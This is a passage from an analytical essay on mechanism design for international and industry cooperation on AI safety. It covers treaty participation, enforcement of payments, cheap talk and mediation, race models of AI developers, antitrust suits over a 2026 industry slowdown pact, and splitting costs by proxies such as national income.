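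With the same spread of costs, a treaty can achieve the ideal outcome only if each country keeps no more than half of the benefit of its own spending. Otherwise, countries gain too little from cooperating to cover the cost of keeping them honest. Protection against a worldwide catastrophe seems to meet this condition. If countries A, B and C face equal losses, A receives only a third of the benefit of its safety spending.

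But these results assume that the whole treaty collapses if one country refuses to join. If the others would carry on without it, a country that refuses loses nothing and saves its contribution. Martimort and Sand-Zantman prove that the only possible outcome is then the one with no treaty. At the other extreme, if members could threaten to stop all their efforts, the ideal outcome would always be possible, but nobody would believe that threat because carrying it out would hurt the members too.

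In the proof, each country is too small to affect the total. This describes C better than A or B, since only C can refuse without stopping the programme. Any mechanism that needs money from states in C's position therefore fails when participation is voluntary. This includes Lindahl prices and the Clarke–Groves tax, under which C pays $200bn for protection it values at $50bn.

The model's countries hide their costs but agree on what a cleaner world is worth, whereas states that disagree about AI risk would also disagree about the value of each other's safety work. If every state that chose the fixed payment had to pay the same amount, and C had to accept it, the payment for the $600bn programme could not exceed $50bn.

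### Collecting from a government

Making a state pay is easier before the programme starts than after. If A refused to pay its Clarke–Groves tax of $150bn, B and C could refuse to begin, and would do so gladly because together they lose $150bn if the programme goes ahead. The same threat would not make C pay, because C would rather have no programme than pay its share.

Scoring penalties, lost bets and promises tied to a settlement event come due after the state that owes the money has got what it wanted from the deal. Martimort and Sand-Zantman study a mild version of this problem, in which countries contribute to the fund after making their efforts. If a country fails to pay, the others abandon the treaty from the next period on. If payment is guaranteed, the ideal is possible as long as no more than half of the benefit stays at home. Without that guarantee, the limit falls to 44% if countries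 value the next period's benefits at 90% of today's, and to zero if they value them at 50%.

Governments do repay large debts without a court to force them. They want to borrow again, they fear losing trade, and their own citizens may hold some of the bonds. Courts can help a little where a government has agreed to be sued. After Argentina defaulted on its bonds in 2001, some bondholders pursued it for about 15 years, and in 2012 they had an Argentine navy ship detained in Ghana for more than two months. Most of them were paid only after a new government chose to settle in 2016.

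A state that owes a penalty after an AI catastrophe has weaker reasons to pay. It may not expect to take part in another such scheme, so it gains little from a reputation for paying what it owes on its forecasts. Its own citizens would also lose nothing if it defaulted. The safety fund could change that by selling B's promise as a bond, since B's own banks and pension funds might buy some of it. Defaulting would then hurt B's own voters, but B's government would still have to raise $2 trillion to pay.

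The alternative is escrow, in which each state deposits money with a third party at the start. Full collateral would be so expensive that the menu of contracts would no longer sort the states. Governments also have reason to hesitate because a state can lose access to money held abroad over an unrelated dispute, as Russia did in 2022 when Western governments froze about $300bn of its central bank's reserves.

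Even a deposit of that size from each state would support only a very small levy under the Brier rule. If shading is to stay within one percentage point, the levy on honest reports would raise only $900m towards the $600bn programme.

### When only words are left

If nobody can collect the payments, a state's report is what economists call cheap talk, a message that costs nothing to send and that nobody can check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 how much such messages can convey when the sender and receiver want somewhat different things.

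Suppose only state A knows the risk, which is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 10%. State B will set its safety spending based on its best estimate of the risk, but A would like B to act as if the risk were one percentage point higher. B will not believe an exact figure, because if it did, A would always add a point. A can still credibly say whether the risk is "low" or "high" if both understand "low" to mean below 3%. B then acts as if the risk were 1.5% or 6.5%, the middle of each range. When the true risk is exactly 3%, A wants B to act on 4%, which is equally far from 1.5% and 6.5%, so A has no reason to lie whether the risk is above or below 3%.

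No finer message would be credible. If A wanted a tenth of a point more than B, it could use up to seven grades, but if it wanted 2.5 points more, it could convey nothing. States with similar interests can therefore use cheap talk to share rough information, but not the precise probabilities that Lindahl prices and the Clarke–Groves tax require.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a bargain would spare both of them the losses of war. One of his answers is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and gains in bargaining by misrepresenting it. Reporting a low estimate of AI risk can likewise improve a state's bargaining position. A state that reports a 1% risk implies to the others that it does not need an agreement and should have to concede little to get one.

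States can make their claims about AI risk more credible by taking actions that a bluffer would be unwilling to take. A worried state could pause its own most advanced project. A state that thinks the risk is low could press on with work that would frighten anyone who thought the risk was high, though this is more dangerous.

Mediation can partly overcome the problem. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) use mechanism design to analyse disputes, and find that a mediator who can only make recommendations can do as well as an arbitrator who can enforce them. The mediator hears from each side in confidence, then makes recommendations that do not reveal to a strong state that its opponent is weak.

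An example shows why this helps. Two states dispute something worth 100, and fighting would destroy 30 of it. A strong state beats a weak one 90% of the time, so it expects 63 from a fight. Against another strong state its chances are even, so it expects 35. It will therefore reject an equal split if it knows that its opponent is weak. But if the mediator sometimes recommends an equal split when both states are strong and sometimes when only one is, a strong state cannot tell from the recommendation whether its opponent is strong. It will accept 50 if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its opponent is also strong.

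Hörner and colleagues point out that direct talks cannot achieve as much because they do not allow this confidentiality. The method suits two states deciding whether to race each other, since refusing a deal means a costly contest. It is less useful for a shared safety programme, because C is protected even if it does not pay, and a mediator cannot make that option less attractive by keeping something secret.

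### Who holds a state's belief

The worked example defined a state's belief as the estimate its government would act on if nobody were watching. A real government may have no such estimate. Its safety agency might put the risk at 10%, its finance ministry at 1% and its armed forces somewhere in between.

A proper scoring rule elicits the belief of whoever both chooses the report and bears the penalty. If different people do these, the rule may not elicit anyone's belief. A government could also lower its reported estimate without lying by letting the ministry with the lowest estimate answer. The mechanism could require each state to name the responsible body in advance, but a government that expected a smaller penalty under a sceptical body would name that one.

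Changes of government do more damage to mechanisms that settle late. In the earlier choice between paying $100bn now and promising $2 trillion if a settlement event occurs, suppose the event is equally likely to fall in any of ten years, and A's ministers expect to be in office for four of them and ignore what happens afterwards. If they believe the event has a 10% chance of occurring, the promise has an expected cost of $200bn to the country but only $80bn to them, so they would choose it. The break-even belief rises from 5% to 12.5%, so A, B and C would all choose the promise, and their choices would not show how their beliefs differ.

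The Clarke–Groves tax suffers less from this problem, because the payment and much of the political credit for the decision come immediately. Ministers who care only about their own term would still undervalue protection against a danger decades away, and would honestly report that lower value.

### What a risk estimate gives away

A government with an unusually capable AI system may have especially good reason to worry, so rivals can infer something about the system from the government's risk estimate. Suppose government B thinks there is a 20% chance that government A has secretly made a breakthrough. A's experts would have an 80% chance of concluding that the risk is at least 10% if A had made a breakthrough, but only a 10% chance if it had not. If A honestly reports a risk of at least 10%, B should raise its estimate of the chance of a breakthrough from 20% to 67%.

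State A might understate its estimate to hide the breakthrough, or exaggerate it to suggest one. Neither motive depends on what A would pay, so A would still report falsely even if the designer had carefully balanced the levy against the scoring penalty. The two-stage mechanism that publishes a combined probability has another drawback, because it works by making the shared evidence public.

The states could encrypt their reports and have software publish only the decision and the bills. With three states, those results can still reveal what one of them believes. A's tax of $150bn shows that the net values of B and C sum to −$150bn. C knows that its own net value is −$150bn, so it can infer that B's is zero and that B therefore puts the probability at 4%. Contracts tied to a settlement event reveal less, since A's choice to pay now shows only that it puts the event's probability above 5%.

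*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites earlier work which found that revealing capabilities usually makes a technology race safer. The exception is a highly rivalrous race in which cutting corners almost guarantees victory. But a state that is ahead may prefer to hide its lead even if this increases the danger to everyone.

### Restraint is not money

In the examples so far, states contribute money, but their most valuable contribution may be to slow AI development. Restraint differs from money because one competitor may gain what another gives up.

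In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of total performance. If a disaster happens, nobody collects the prize and everyone suffers a loss. In one version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

Suppose two developers are evenly matched under those rules. The careful one would cause a disaster 2% of the time if it won, and the careless one 20% of the time, so the overall risk is 11%. If the careful developer halves its performance, its chance of winning falls from a half to a third, and the risk rises to 14%. Even if slowing down made the careful developer perfectly safe, the risk would be 13.3%, because the careless one would win two-thirds of the time.

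A mechanism that obtained honest beliefs and then called for restraint in proportion to them would therefore slow the wrong competitor. It would call for the most restraint from A, which fears a catastrophe most, and almost none from C. If both developers halved their performance, neither would gain on the other, but that requires equal restraint, regardless of what each believes.

Compensating the worried developer may not help either. Jensen and colleagues model developers who disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe, and compare selling computing power at half price to one or the other. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the disagreement is large enough, it is safer to subsidise the developer that thinks safety is hard. With a smaller disagreement, that subsidy often reduces safety. If each developer can cause a disaster whether or not it wins, subsidising the worried one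 is not always safer, even when the disagreement is large.

The results also depend on how much each developer expects to lose in a disaster. When one developer expects to lose more, subsidising its less worried rival is often safer. The less worried developer is more inclined to cut corners when it falls behind, and subsidising its competitor pushes it to do so. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model under many sets of assumptions, but did not prove that they hold in general. In the model, a very large subsidy to one developer can always make a disaster unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety.

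A lead lost through restraint is also hard to give back. A fund can refund money if the settlement event never happens, and the expected-externality payments of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet move money between members, but nobody can return a year's lead to a state that slowed down over a false alarm. States could instead promise to slow down only if a warning appears, if they could observe each other's computing power well enough to know that everyone had slowed down.

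In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

### Companies under one government

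A government can compel its companies to take part and to pay, which removes several obstacles. Chen and Zeckhauser (2016), in *Collective Action in an Asymmetric World*, note that a central authority with powers to tax and spend can readily provide an efficient level of a public good. For the same reason, Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2012), in *Solving the Global Warming Problem*, warn against assuming that the successes of domestic regulation will carry over to treaties. A market in pollution permits works among firms that must join it, but states that would have to buy many permits may prefer no market.

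If A, B and C were companies in one country, their government could run the Clarke–Groves tax, make C pay even though C loses by it, and keep the $150bn surplus. Or it could charge each company no more than the programme is worth to that company, and cover the $200bn shortfall from general taxes. The three states have no outsider to do either.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) formally treats AI regulation as mechanism design, with the regulator as the designer and the companies that provide models as the participants. It relies on the revelation principle, a standard result in the field. Under this principle, if any mechanism can achieve the regulator's goal, so can one in which the companies report their private information directly and honesty is their best reply. The principle does not guarantee that any mechanism can achieve the goal.

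A government's power to compel companies does not help when penalties are too large for a company to pay, or when a company's private test results are evidence for everyone else. A company can also move abroad. Jensen and colleagues note that countries may regulate too little in order to outcompete one another. Rivalry between states can therefore also weaken the mechanisms a government imposes on its own companies.

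### Companies acting alone

Companies that try to solve the problem without a government risk breaking antitrust law. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California.

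According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. They are suing under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade, and want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They built their complaint from the companies' own public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

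Huamani reports that the subscribers object to what they call the "shortcut" of replacing individual accountability with collective restraint. They do not object to a company that slows down by itself or to companies that ask the government for regulation. The law, as they read it, permits a company to slow down by itself, but this kind of restraint carries the greatest competitive disadvantage because the company may lose the race to a less careful one.

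These mechanisms would give such plaintiffs more evidence than a few public statements. Under a Clarke–Groves scheme for a joint slowdown, each rival would tell the others or a common agent how much it valued slowing down, follow a joint decision on how fast to develop its products, and pay a charge if its report changed that decision. A fund for safety research should carry less legal risk, because its members could keep competing as hard as before.

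Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. The government's early response was hostile. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and a later Law360 headline reads *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

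That suspicion has a basis, because a company that is already ahead gains if everyone agrees to slow down, whatever it believes about the danger. Its support for a slowdown is therefore weak evidence that it is afraid.

Antitrust specialists mostly oppose a special exemption too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a group of specialists from across the political spectrum. The most common answer was that AI companies need no exemption but would benefit from official guidance, such as a Justice Department letter about a specific plan. One respondent thought a standard-setting body could address safety under existing law. Another noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

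A third respondent doubted that courts may weigh safety against competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision that struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The lawyer Evan Miller is more optimistic, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes give companies more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

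A single government could remove this obstacle, though not the others. It could pass an exemption, or collect the companies' reports and set the pace itself.

### Paying by proxy

States already share the cost of many joint projects, usually without asking what each member believes. The United Nations divides its regular budget using a scale of assessments that starts from each country's national income, averaged over several years, and gives discounts for heavy debt and low income per head. Each member pays between 0.001% and 22% of the budget. For 2025–2027, the United States pays 22% and China about 20%.

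UN dues are based largely on national income, which countries can check far more easily than one another's beliefs about AI risk. Countries still bargain over the formula, and in 2000 American pressure lowered the maximum share from 25% to 22%. Enforcement is also weak, since the main penalty for a country that falls two years behind is losing its vote in the General Assembly.

Laws on AI safety use measurable quantities too. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A Californian law signed in 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500m. These developers must publish their safety procedures, report serious incidents and give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. The European code of practice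 for general-purpose models comes closer to eliciting beliefs. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of serious harms, though they may use words instead of numbers.

None of these rules requires a developer to pay into a fund according to the risk it reports. A developer may still have reason to understate the risk, because a high estimate could lead a regulator to delay its product. Computing power is also an imperfect proxy, since a developer can stay just below the threshold or find ways to get the same ability from less training.

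Suppose A, B and C split the cost of the $600bn programme in proportion to national income, 5:3:2. A pays $300bn, B $180bn and C $120bn, whatever they say about the risk. If they then decide by majority vote whether to go ahead, no state can gain by voting against its own interest. A and B vote yes, C votes no, and the programme goes ahead. The payments cover the cost exactly.

The vote doesn't account for how much each state values the programme. If B's estimate were 2% instead of 4%, the programme would be worth $650bn to the three states together, still more than it costs. But B would value it at only $100bn, so B and C would vote it down. Under the Clarke–Groves tax, it would have gone ahead. C also loses $70bn under the original vote, so it would have to be bound in advance or have another reason to stay, such as membership of a wider organisation.

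States can therefore use proxies instead of reported beliefs to divide the bill, but not to decide how large it should be. They cannot tell from national income whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1% or 10%, and the programme is worth building only if that chance is high enough. If each state would lose $10 trillion, the programme is worth $750bn at a shared estimate of 5% and $300bn at 2%.

A panel of independent forecasters, rather than the states that pay, could supply that estimate. The states could reward the panel for accuracy on questions that resolve soon. The panel's members would owe nothing if they reported a high risk, which removes the strongest reason to understate it. The states would still care about the estimate, so they would compete to choose the panel. They would also have to decide how much of their secret evidence to show its members.
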